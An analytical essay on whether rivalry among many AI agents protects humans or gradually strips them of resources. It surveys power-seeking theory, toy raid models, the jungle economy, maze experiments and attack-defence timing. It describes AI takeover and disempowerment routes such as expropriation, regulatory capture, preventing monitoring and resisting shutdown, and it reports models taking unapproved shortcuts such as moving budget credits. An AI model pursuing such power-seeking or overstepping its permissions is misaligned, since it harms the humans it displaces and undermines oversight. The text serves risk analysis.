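# Whether competition among many AI agents for finite resources protects or squeezes humans

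## What the question asks

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a language model with access to tools, that pursues an objective over many steps with little supervision. People already use agents to write and deploy software, navigate the web and carry out long workflows. Much of the writing on the dangers of more capable agents is about a single system that comes to dominate the world. There could instead be many systems of comparable strength with different goals. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the first outcome unipolar and the second multipolar.

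The question is what happens to humans when power is spread among many AI agents and each seeks a little more than it has. Rivalry might keep humans safe, because no agent can get far ahead of the others. It might also leave humans much worse off, because every agent is looking for something to gain and humans aren't competing.

### Why agents with unrelated goals want the same things

Agents with different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones, because space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and the standard illustration is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) describes a machine that cares only about playing chess but still ends up resisting shutdown and stealing resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computing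 power to run its algorithms and could use money to pay for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to acquire both, by breaking into computers or robbing banks if nothing stops it.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) thinks of power as the number of options an agent has, an idea that Alexander Turner and colleagues have formalized in a theorem. He also gives an example of how rivalry can make a resource worth taking just to keep it from someone else. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and rewarded them only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders. Both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps. The hiders locked up ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to get over the walls.

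Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three often conflated claims about how far agents would go: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Even the second claim is hard to infer from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but still wouldn't rob a bank. The familiar AI takeover story needs the third claim, and he argues that the leading arguments fail to establish it.

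The worry about many mildly power-seeking agents requires only a weak form of the second claim and some way for small gains to add up. Thorstad's objection still applies, because an agent that cares about human welfare might decline even a small gain at human expense. But an aversion to causing catastrophe restrains an agent only when its own act looks catastrophic, and causing one-twentieth of a slow loss may seem minor.

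### What "mild" can mean

The word covers several different properties, and they behave differently once many agents share a world.

An agent might have a weak drive and seldom go beyond what its task allows. Current systems look roughly like this. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent facing a cloud-budget shortfall could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Overall, the models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. When the experimenters blocked the official route, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline. The figures don't show why the models took shortcuts, and the cause may be a habit of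 cutting corners more than any interest in resources. The effect of blocking the official route still seems relevant to a world of scarcity, where legitimate ways of getting things done may be unavailable more often.

Or the agent might stop once it has enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that some goals are easy to satisfy and others concern only the near future. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources for better chess. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants to human hunger: almost anyone will steal food if they have no other way to eat, so a stable society provides another way. According to the essay, AI developers could do the same for an AI that wants something easy to provide, such as a high score, but this would not work indefinitely,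 because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would remain at high risk of taking control.

But an AI with a limited goal may still seek unlimited resources. The Alignment Forum article *Mild optimization* describes an AI whose only aim is that at least one car be pink. Even after it has painted one car, an AI that maximises its expected success prefers a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to a 0.999 chance, and it can always use more resources to raise that chance.

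The remaining sense is poor optimisation, which is less reassuring than it might seem, because an agent's mistakes do not remove its tendency to keep more options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides three possible outcomes into a group of one and a group of two, and assigns them the values 10, 5 and 0 in each of the six possible orders. A perfect optimiser picks from the larger group in four of the six cases. A noisy agent, which only tends towards better outcomes, almost always picks from the larger group in those four cases too. The paper proves corresponding tendencies for agents that accept any outcome above a threshold.

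### Two claims about the same rivalry

A contested resource is something finite that several parties want, such as land, energy, computing power, money or political influence. A contender is an agent that tries to gain or keep it. A third party holds or needs the resource but does not compete for it. Humans are the third parties that matter here. This is partly a simplification, because many humans compete hard for land and money, and some may have AI agents competing on their behalf.

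Third parties can lose out even when no one means to harm them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies AI assistants that help one user in a space shared with someone else, and finds that the help can reduce that other person's influence over what happens. How often it did so in these settings depended heavily on the objective the designers gave the assistant, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage.

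The protection claim holds that competition among AIs is good for humans. Each AI wants more resources, so each has reason to fear any other AI that gets much more. If they are of comparable strength, they can resist or punish one that tries to pull ahead, which creates a balance of power that no AI can dominate. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) describes a situation in which the systems have different goals, each has only partial power over the world, and none can destroy or control the others. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes something similar, a more or less stable equilibrium among large numbers of AIs of roughly equivalent power. The claim needs one further step to cover humans. In the strongest version of that step, an AI that seized human property would become stronger, so its rivals would stop it for their own sake, which would protect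 humans even though no one set out to do so.

The squeeze claim starts from the same rivalry. Each AI looks for the easiest gains. Other AIs guard what they hold and retaliate, while humans do so less effectively or not at all. Because the AIs deter one another, they all turn to what humans hold, and an AI that holds back out of kindness falls behind those that don't. Nobody has to plan this, and the AIs don't have to cooperate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AIs to an invasive species. Predator and prey can coexist because they occupy different niches, but developers design AI systems to do what humans do. Human activity is itself now driving a mass extinction that no one intended. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that humans, unlike threatened species, can hold legal title to their resources and vote on the rules governing the newcomers.

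### Why "no AI dominates" and "humans keep what they have" are different outcomes

The argument that competition protects humans is strongest in its claim that no single AI will come to rule the others. It is a further claim that this protects humans, and some arithmetic shows how large the gap is between the two claims.

Suppose the world contains 1,000 units of some resource. Humans hold 400 and twenty AIs hold 30 each. The AIs guard their holdings well enough that none can profitably take from another, so they take only from humans, at 2 units a year each. Each AI's tendency to take is mild, at 0.2% of the world's total a year, but together they take 40 units a year.

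| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Each AI | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| All twenty AIs | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Largest AI's share of the world | 3% | 4% | 5% |

After ten years humans have none of the resources, and no AI has ever held more than 5% of them. Someone watching for a dominant AI would have seen twenty equally powerful ones throughout.

Here too, the effect of mildness depends on its kind. A weak drive or clumsiness only delays the humans' loss. If each AI takes its 2 units only one year in twenty, humans last about 200 years instead of ten, and if half of the AIs' attempts fail, humans last twenty years. A limited appetite can leave humans with something. If every AI stops at 40 units, the taking ends after five years and humans keep 200. But that result depends on the number of AIs. In this version, adding AIs makes dominance less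 likely but doesn't protect the humans. Forty AIs that start with 15 units each and want only 10 more would take all 400 units, though none would hold more than 2.5% of the total.

One AI could also dominate without taking anything from humans. It could absorb the other nineteen, hold 600 units, and leave the humans' 400 alone. Humans would keep those units for as long as the AI chose to let them.

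This shows only that the outcomes can differ, not that they will. The example assumes that AIs guard their property perfectly and humans not at all, that AIs lose nothing by taking resources, that no law prevents it, and that no AI objects when its rivals grow at human expense. It also assumes a fixed total. If the total grew to 2,000 units and humans still held 400, their share would fall from 40% to 20% even though they had lost nothing. Whether humans have enough food depends on the amount they hold, but their political influence depends more on their share.

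Carlsmith builds the distinction into his account of the risk. He is concerned with humans as a whole being permanently disempowered, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many", and he counts power-seeking in aggregate when he asks whether it will reach that point. He compares humans to chimpanzees, which are disempowered even though no single human or human institution rules the world. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in ways their designers did not intend, and also drove and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. Both conditions could hold without any one system in charge.

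He cautions against relying too much on the chimpanzee comparison, since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution and humans will have considerable control over how they build AI. He also notes that an AI seeking power would have to contend with other AIs, which could slow it down. Grace compares AIs to corporations, which are goal-directed, are far more capable than any individual, and seek power. An argument that a population of AIs is dangerous seems to apply to a population of companies too, yet people have so far kept the problems with companies within bounds. She allows that there may be good reasons for the difference, for instance that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat. Anyone arguing that AIs are dangerous then has to state those reasons and show that they don't hold for AIs.

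### Three ways to lose

"Takes 2 units a year" leaves out how the units are taken. Carlsmith lists ways AI systems might gain power, from hacking to selling services. Third parties can lose out from these through force, changes in rules or changes in prices.

Loss by force is expropriation, the taking of what someone owns without consent or payment. It includes stealing money, hacking computers and seizing infrastructure, as well as using weapons or threats to take property. The protection claim addresses this kind of loss most directly, because a seizure is usually visible and makes the AI behind it stronger.

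AI agents can change the rules by working through institutions. Carlsmith lists lobbying, regulatory capture and the prevention of monitoring and enforcement; a new tax or a revised ownership law would be other examples. The owner loses the resource lawfully, and there may be no raid to resist. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AIs, answers fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Humans do hold these formal powers today, but political influence is itself a contested resource, and a vote protects its holder less if AI systems shape what voters hear and what legislators want.

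People can lose out through prices without any wrongdoing. Competing buyers drive up the price of what people need, or competing sellers drive down the price of what people offer, including their labour. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who concluded from a 2001 model that machine intelligence has "Malthusian implications for population and wages". Carlsmith observes that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, by selling goods and services that people are glad to buy. An AI has a reason to stop a rival from seizing human property, because the seizure would strengthen the rival. It has much less reason to stop the rival from buying that property at the asking price, because it can bid too.

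## What formal models say about power shared among many agents

Alexander Turner and colleagues treat an agent's power as how well it could do across the range of goals it might have. They defined this precisely for a single agent and wrote it as POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word. Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, extended the definition to several agents in 2021 and proved a result about how much POWER competing agents can have between them.

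### POWER for one agent

In the simplest version, an agent has a set of actions and a probability distribution over reward functions. Each reward function scores the actions according to one possible goal. For each goal, take the score of the best action. POWER is the average of those best scores:

POWER = E[ max over a of r(a) ]

Here r is a reward function drawn from the distribution, a is an action, and E stands for the average. Suppose a customer is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and scores 1 for getting the right drink and 0 otherwise. The customer's POWER is 1 in a café that serves both drinks and 1/2 in a café that serves only tea. Adding cocoa to the menu would not change either value, because this customer never wants cocoa. POWER therefore depends on which goals an agent might have as well as on its options.

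Thorstad explains that, for an agent that acts over many steps, Turner and colleagues measure POWER by the value of the best plan available from the agent's current state. They leave out the reward for the current state and rescale the result so that it stays finite even when the agent cares about the distant future. They prove that a state with more options has at least as much POWER under most reward functions. Here "most" means that, if you shuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the other.

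### POWER for several agents

How well one agent can do usually depends on the others. In Stavrianos's example of a team project, you can do very well if your teammates carry out all your instructions, and very badly if they spend the meeting smashing your laptop. Your POWER therefore depends on their behaviour as well as your own options.

He models this as a Bayesian game. Each player has a type, which determines its goal. The players choose their actions simultaneously, and each receives a reward that depends on its type and on what everyone did. A strategy assigns an action, or a random mix of actions, to each type. The POWER of player i is then:

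POWER(i) = E[ max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

In this formula, tᵢ is the player's type, σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and fᵢ is the player's expected reward. The formula takes the expected reward from the player's best action for each goal it might have, with the other players' strategies held fixed, and averages these rewards. The result is what the player could get by playing perfectly, which may be more than it actually gets.

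Stavrianos's theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and it equals c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof is short:

1. Pick any strategies for the players. Their expected rewards add up to c, because the rewards add up to c in every possible outcome.
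2. Each player's POWER is at least its expected reward, because it could always carry on with its present strategy.
3. Add this up over all the players, and total POWER is at least c.
4. The total equals c only if every player's POWER equals its expected reward. That means nobody could gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Total POWER exceeds c by the sum of the gains that players are missing. Stavrianos suggests that as agents get smarter and take more of their opportunities, POWER becomes scarcer, and one player tends to gain it at another's expense. He calls this power-scarcity.

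### Two AIs and a human

Suppose two AIs and a human hold 3 units each. Each AI must make one raid, which brings it 1 unit if it succeeds. Raids on the human always succeed, and raids on the other AI succeed half the time. The human cannot act. All three want only units, so there is no need to average over goals.

If the AIs raid each other, each expects to gain and lose half a unit, so everyone expects to end up with 3. But either AI could have expected 3.5 by raiding the human instead, so its POWER is 3.5. The human's POWER is 3, which is what it gets when both AIs leave it alone.

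| What the AIs do | POWER of A | POWER of B | POWER of the human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B raid each other | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 10 |
| A raids the human, B raids A | 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 9.5 |
| A and B both raid the human | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Only the last row is an equilibrium, because an AI expects half a unit more from raiding the human whatever its rival does. There are only ever nine units to share. The first row totals 10 because it includes two missed opportunities worth half a unit each.

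The theorem correctly gives the equilibrium total as 9, but the total doesn't determine who loses, which depends on the difference in defences. If raids on the human succeeded only a quarter of the time, the AIs would do better to raid each other, and all three players would expect to hold 3 units, again totalling 9. Power-scarcity is therefore compatible with humans losing most of what they have or losing nothing.

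But equal defences aren't quite enough to protect the human. If every raid succeeds half the time, the AIs have no reason to prefer either target. If each tosses a coin to choose, the AIs would average 3.25 units each and the human 2.5. The human loses because the AIs sometimes raid it and it never raids them.

A human might benefit from spending resources on better defences. If spending one unit cut the success rate of raids on the human to a quarter, the AIs would raid each other and the human would keep 2 units instead of 1. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) studies a similar choice in a two-player game. A player can choose a risky option, which normally gives a reward of 3 but gives nothing if the other player turns hostile, or a safe option, which always gives 2. The paper defines one agent's power over another as the most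 it could reduce the other's reward by changing its action for one step. The risky option exposes a player to a loss of 3, so a player that values avoiding each unit of exposure at more than a third of a unit of reward should choose the safe option.

Their measure gives an odd result for the raids. While the AIs are raiding each other, either could switch to raiding the human, who would then lose 1 unit, so each has power 1 over the human. Once both are raiding the human, neither can do anything worse, so each has zero power over the human. Li and Dennis note that, under their definition, an agent whose every action is equally bad for someone has no power over them. The measure is useful for detecting when someone is exposed to a change in an agent's behaviour, but it would miss a loss that has already become routine.

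### What if the total can grow?

Real interests are rarely constant-sum, because AIs and humans can trade, and new technology can make a given amount of land or energy go further. Stavrianos places constant-sum games at one end of a spectrum and games in which all players have identical rewards at the other. He suspects that with identical rewards, all players can have their maximum POWER at the same time, but he doesn't prove this or give a formula for the cases in between. A follow-up project proposed a measure of how well players' interests align, but left open how to connect it with the scarcity of POWER.

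The example shows why the cases in between matter. If each AI can produce new units instead of raiding, and production brings in 1.5 units, both AIs will produce. They will have 4.5 units each and the human will still have 3.

Now suppose production brings in only 0.8 units. The AIs could raise the total to 10.6 by producing, but each gets more from raiding the human, so they raid, and the total stays at 9. The human is left with 1 unit, although if the AIs had produced instead, they would still have gained and the human would have lost nothing. The possibility of economic growth therefore doesn't refute the claim that competition squeezes humans. Humans are safe from seizure only if an AI gains more by producing than by taking, which depends on both how productive the AIs are and how well humans can defend what they own.

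### Gans's jungle

In the three-player example, every raid is worth the same amount. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts with a harsher model, adapted from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In this "jungle" economy, the stronger take whatever they want from the weaker, using force consumes no resources, and nobody can form a coalition. Gans adds one AI to a population of humans of varying strength. If the AI is stronger than any individual human, and would still benefit from more resources when it had nearly everything, then in the only equilibrium it takes everything.

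Gans then assumes that the AI starts with no power and must spend resources to gain it, so it robs the weakest person first and uses the proceeds to become strong enough to rob the next. Suppose five people hold 10 units each, and the AI must spend 0, 4, 6, 8 and 12 units to overcome them, from weakest to strongest. It robs the first four and ends up with 22 units, but leaves the fifth alone because it would spend 12 units to get 10. More generally, the AI takes everything if each person's holdings are worth more than the extra strength needed to seize them. To start, it must also be able to take something from the weakest person without spending anything. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine it doing this through persuasion or trade.

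Gans's main conclusion is more optimistic. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in gaining power. An AI that wants paperclips would then face the same problem with this new AI as humans face with the paperclip maker. The new AI would be stronger, have its own goal, and take the paperclip maker's resources. The paperclip maker foresees this and never switches the new AI on. Without that power, AIs can get resources only through voluntary trade, so he concludes that they cannot make humans worse off.

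The argument assumes that an AI can't gain power while keeping its own goals. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if it can, and he leaves that question to AI researchers. The result also doesn't cover AIs that people build to gain power. Even if every exchange is voluntary, people who take no part in it can still lose out through higher prices.

### Limited appetite, multiplied

An exception in the jungle model seems to help the case for mild AIs. An AI that wants less than the total leaves the rest, so one AI satisfied with 1% of all resources leaves 99%. A world with that AI in it could be almost the same as ours.

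Gans's model has only one AI, so the exception is weak evidence about a population. If N AIs are each satisfied with a fraction k of the total, humans can keep at most 1 − Nk. Fifty AIs that each want 1% leave half, and a hundred leave nothing. Halving what each AI wants doesn't help if the number of AIs doubles, and developers can copy software much more easily than they can reliably change its goals.

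Competition among AIs doesn't protect humans in the jungle model. An agent can take only from someone weaker, so AIs of exactly equal strength can't take from one another, but they can all take from humans. If their appetites are unlimited, together they end up with everything, though no single AI dominates. The 1,000-unit example has the same outcome, but here it follows from the rule about strength. If AIs with unlimited appetites differ in strength, the strongest also takes from its rivals and dominates.

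Whether many AIs together want more resources than one AI does depends on what they want. If each of a hundred copies wants to hold 1% of all resources itself, together they want everything. But if they all want the world to contain at least one pink car, a single car satisfies them all, provided they don't keep using resources to become more certain that it exists.

A mixed population may be no better for humans than its greediest member. Suppose 99 AIs are each satisfied with 0.1% of resources and one has no limit. The 99 take 9.9% between them, and the last takes the other 90.1%. In the jungle model, the others have no reason to stop it because they already have all they want. This is perhaps the least realistic part of the extension, since a satisfied AI would have good reason to worry about one that held 90% of the world. The model leaves out both fear of what a rival might do later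 and coalitions, which are the usual way for the weak to resist the strong.

### A human and an AI in a maze

Stavrianos and Gans assume that the players want the same units. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) reports experiments at the company Gladstone AI that test whether conflict appears when two agents have unrelated goals. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI, and both move around a maze with 31 open cells. Each of the 961 possible pairs of positions has a random reward for the human and a separate random reward for the AI.

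The human learns its best behaviour first, while the AI moves at random. The experimenters then hold the human's behaviour fixed and train the AI to do as well as it can against it. They reason that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that we would seem to be standing still. After repeating this over many pairs of goals, they calculate each agent's POWER at every pair of positions and the correlation between the two sets of values. A correlation of 1 would mean that both agents find the same positions valuable, while a negative correlation means that positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other.

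| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the goals were unrelated. In one comparison between short-sighted agents, the human stays in the same place while the AI moves from a corridor to a junction, where it has more choices. The human's POWER falls about 4%, from 0.680 to 0.653. The agents couldn't bump into each other in this version, so the AI's movements affected the human only by changing which rewards were within reach. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was.

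Stopping the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects depending on how far ahead they looked. Short-sighted agents got in each other's way when they were close together, so both did better to keep apart, and their interests became slightly less opposed. Far-sighted agents' interests became more opposed, because the AI could now trap the human. The AI had the most POWER exactly when the human was in a dead-end corridor off one corner of the maze and the AI was close enough to block the way out. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly as the experimenters increased the weight the agents gave to future rewards.

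In an earlier experiment in the same series, on a three-by-three grid, the two agents' POWER had a correlation of about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated. This correlation rose to zero only when the goals had a positive correlation of about 0.2. The exact threshold depends on how the experimenters blended shared goals with unrelated ones, but the experiment suggests that an AI's indifference to humans may not be enough to avoid conflict with them.

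The design favours that conclusion because the human can't adapt after the AI arrives, while the AI responds perfectly. That is a reasonable picture of a contender facing a third party, but it leaves out any human response, such as changing the rules or switching the AI off. The experimenters describe their results as existence proofs, based on particular examples, not a systematic survey. With only one AI in the maze, the experiments also can't show whether a second would make things worse for the human or keep the first one busy.

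### Whether AIs would want power in this sense

Turner has since added a warning to his website's copy of Stavrianos's article. The article treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which Turner now calls a misconception. He argues that reward in training works more like a setting that controls how strongly each example changes the system. A system trained with a certain reward may therefore not have that reward, or anything like it, as its goal.

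Despite this warning, if some agents do want more of a fixed resource, their POWER still adds up as Stavrianos proved. But the warning means we can't conclude that most trained systems will try to acquire resources just because most of the reward functions a developer might use favour doing so.

Thorstad objects to the same argument on different grounds. He argues that Turner and colleagues prove a result about keeping options open, in particular about avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. POWER is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so it is also useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to deal with.

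Thorstad then challenges the theorem with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. Either we can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

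Thorstad's last objection concerns the shuffling of rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a set of values that is valid on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with it. Similarly, training might reliably produce AIs that are unwilling to harm people, even if the great majority of shuffled values would permit harm.

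These objections seem strong against the claim that most AIs will seek power by default. They are weaker against the squeeze claim, which can be true even if only a minority of AIs seek power. Suppose that each AI has a 2% chance of being willing to take from humans. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one AI in a hundred is willing is about 87%. They may well not be independent, because developers run many copies of a few models, so nearly all of the AIs might be willing or nearly all unwilling. One willing AI is also a much smaller problem than a hundred, unless it is strong and the others don't stop it. Thorstad's argument therefore leaves the squeeze possible but makes it harder to call it the default outcome.

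Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the claim that power is useful for many final goals and finds some truth in it. But he doubts how much it helps with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its goals. This is less of a problem when the choice is between more and less of a single resource, since an agent with 4 units of energy can do everything it could do with 3. But the problem grows when the agent must choose between, say, land and political influence, so we can't use the general argument to predict which human holdings AIs would go after first.

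### Agents that optimise badly

Present AI systems often fail to choose their best action. Stavrianos's inequality still applies to them because it holds for any strategies. Away from equilibrium, though, it only sets a minimum for total POWER, so it constrains how POWER is divided among agents even less than it does at equilibrium.

In the three-player example, the human's expected loss halves if the AIs optimise poorly and choose their targets at random. The human then expects to keep 2 units, compared with 1 at equilibrium and 3 if the AIs raid only each other. Each AI expects 3.5. The AIs gain because they raid and the human doesn't, even if they don't know that the human is the easier target.

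Weak agents might also get better at choosing targets without any planning, by copying whichever agent did best. With two AIs, copying wouldn't lead them to the human. When A raids the human and B raids A, both expect to finish with 3.5 units, because A loses as much from B's raid as B gains. In a larger group, raiding a rival harms only one of many competitors. With twenty AIs that choose among their rivals at random, those that raid humans finish about 0.47 units ahead, on average, of those that raid other AIs. Copying the most successful agents would then steer the whole group towards raiding humans, so in this simple case, adding competitors makes weak agents behave more like perfect ones.

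It is easy to change the assumptions so that this doesn't happen. Humans might improve their defences after the first few raids, the other AIs might punish the raiders, or luck might matter so much that agents learn nothing by copying the richest one. No result described here settles what a large population of weak agents would do over time. Stavrianos's theorem covers a single round of simultaneous moves, and he left longer games for later work. The theorem about noisy decision-makers in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers one decision-maker whose options don't depend on what others choose.

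The mistakes of many weak agents would partly cancel out among the AIs, because an AI that loses a unit in one badly chosen raid can gain one in the next. They wouldn't cancel out for the human, who can lose units in this game but can't win them back.

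## The argument that rival AIs hold each other in check

The argument that competition among AIs protects humans borrows from the way states keep any one of their number from ruling the rest. It has four premises:

1. Several AIs have comparable strength.
2. Defence can keep pace with attack, so an AI that attacks its rivals will probably fail.
3. Each AI would lose a great deal if another came to dominate, so each has reason to resist.
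4. Resisting a would-be dominator also protects humans.

The first three premises support the claim that no AI dominates. Only the fourth is about humans, and it is the weakest.

### How long a lead is too long?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model that bears on the first two premises. They posted it as a draft for comment during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

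In the simplest version, one AI starts its rise first and a second follows after some lag. Once it has risen, the leader needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second AI, and the second AI needs time to prepare a defence. The leader ends up alone if:

attack time < lag + defence time

The model assumes that both AIs take the same time to rise, so that time cancels out. A slower rise therefore helps the second AI only if it also shortens the lag or lengthens the attack.

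They work through two cases, treating all three times as uncertain. The times have no stated unit, and the result doesn't depend on one.

| | Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Defence ready at | Chance that one AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | 63 | almost 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | 18 | about 0.3% |

In the first case, the second AI can defend itself in half the time the leader needs to attack, but it still loses because the attack comes at 6 and the defence would not be ready until 63. In the second case, the defence is ready 12 units before the attack. So "comparable strength" has to mean that the AIs reach a given level at nearly the same time, since an AI that eventually matches the leader may do so too late to defend itself.

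Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer a world with several AIs, but they tentatively argue that one will win. One AI wins if the lag is longer than the attack time, or if defence takes longer than attack, and they think both are fairly likely. For example, someone who is confident that lags will last months and attacks days might put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more.

More AI projects would probably mean smaller gaps between them. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, also argues that a scientific breakthrough takes time to turn into power, and that rivals can often find a way to resist in less time than the leader needs to dominate. For instance, the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did, but this lead didn't give it control of the world.

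But a short lag can matter more if progress speeds up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI project has a six-month lead. Each project needs nine months to reach a crossover point and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. The simple timing model can't represent this advantage, because in that model a finished defence always works, however capable the attacker is.

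### Can defence keep pace with attack?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw their evidence on this mostly from cybersecurity. In their example, an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's systems. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw. If there are a hundred flaws and both sides search at random, they find the same one 1% of the time.

The advantage shifts to the defender only if it can find nearly all the flaws. A defender that fixes 90 of 100 flaws still loses about two times in three to an attacker that finds ten of the original 100. If the defender fixes all of them, the attacker has nothing to use. The advantage may therefore shift from attack to defence as spending on a conflict rises. The cited research on this dates from 2005 to 2019, before today's AI agents, which can help both sides look for flaws.

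An AI that could attack a rival might choose not to. Suppose it values ruling alone at 100, sharing the world with a rival at 50, and surviving a failed attack at 40. It should attack if it has more than a one in six chance of success. If its rivals would retaliate so harshly that failure is worth 0, it should attack only if its chance is better than one in two. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

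Adding more AIs also makes it harder for one to rule alone, because an attacker has to beat all the others. If it has a 90% chance of beating each rival, it has about a 35% chance of beating ten and a 12% chance of beating twenty. An AI that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has a further reason to defend itself first, since a rival may already be preparing an attack.

This calculation assumes that the rivals have different weaknesses. If all twenty run on the same software, one flaw could disable them all, and the attacker's chance would stay at 90%. The number of AIs is therefore a poor guide to how well they would hold each other in check.

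The third premise seems plausible for AIs that each want as much of the same resources as possible. Being permanently disabled is about the worst thing that could happen to such an AI, and a leader that could beat any one rival might lose to several acting together. The premise is weaker for an AI that wants little, shares the leader's goals, or trusts the leader to keep a bargain, if AIs can make such bargains.

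### The weakest shooter

If the first three premises hold, humans might benefit simply because the AIs are busy with each other. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* suggests that an AI might deal with its rivals before attacking humans, who could use the time to rebuild their strength.

A well-known puzzle seems to support this. In *Triple Duel*, a version on a university website, Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80% of the time and Jones 50%. They draw lots for the order of firing, then take turns, each aiming wherever he likes, until only one is alive. Jones is the worst shot, but he has the best chance of surviving:

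| | Accuracy | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 100% | 30% |
| Brown | 80% | 18% |
| Jones | 50% | 52% |

Smith and Brown aim at each other, because each is the other's most dangerous opponent. Jones does best to fire into the air until one of them is dead, because he then gets the first shot at the survivor. If he killed one himself, the other would have the next shot at him.

Half the time, Smith fires before Brown and kills him. Jones then gets one shot at Smith before Smith kills him, so each has a 50% chance of surviving. The other half of the time, Brown fires first and has an 80% chance of killing Smith. If he succeeds, Jones fires first in a duel with Brown, which Jones wins five times in nine. If Brown misses, Smith kills Brown, and Jones again gets one shot at Smith. Jones survives about 54% of the time in this second case, which brings his overall chance to 52%.

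Jones's advantage depends on the rules. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyses a version in which the next shooter is chosen at random each time. Jones still does best, but only narrowly, surviving 36% of the time against 35% for Brown and 29% for Smith.

It also depends on Jones being a fairly good shot. Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* derives general formulas for the random version, which imply that the weakest shooter does better than the strongest only if he is at least 41% as accurate. If Jones hit only 10% of the time, he would survive about 10% of the time. If he couldn't shoot at all, which is closer to the position of humans as third parties, he would never survive, because the duel continues until one person is left.

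The bigger problem with the puzzle is that Jones has nothing worth taking, so anyone who killed him would gain only his absence. Humans are weak compared with the AIs in this argument, but they may well be rich. If AIs start out running on human-owned computers and human-generated electricity, taking these from humans would help an AI against its rivals.

Suppose that in the random version of the duel, whoever kills Jones takes his ammunition and can then fire more often. Smith normally aims at Brown first because, in a duel between the last two, he beats Jones two times in three but Brown only five times in nine. If killing Jones let Smith fire more than 1.6 times as often, he would do better to kill Jones first. Brown would also switch to Jones if it let him fire more than twice as often. If it tripled the killer's rate of fire, both would aim at Jones, and his chance of surviving would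 fall from 36% to about 8%.

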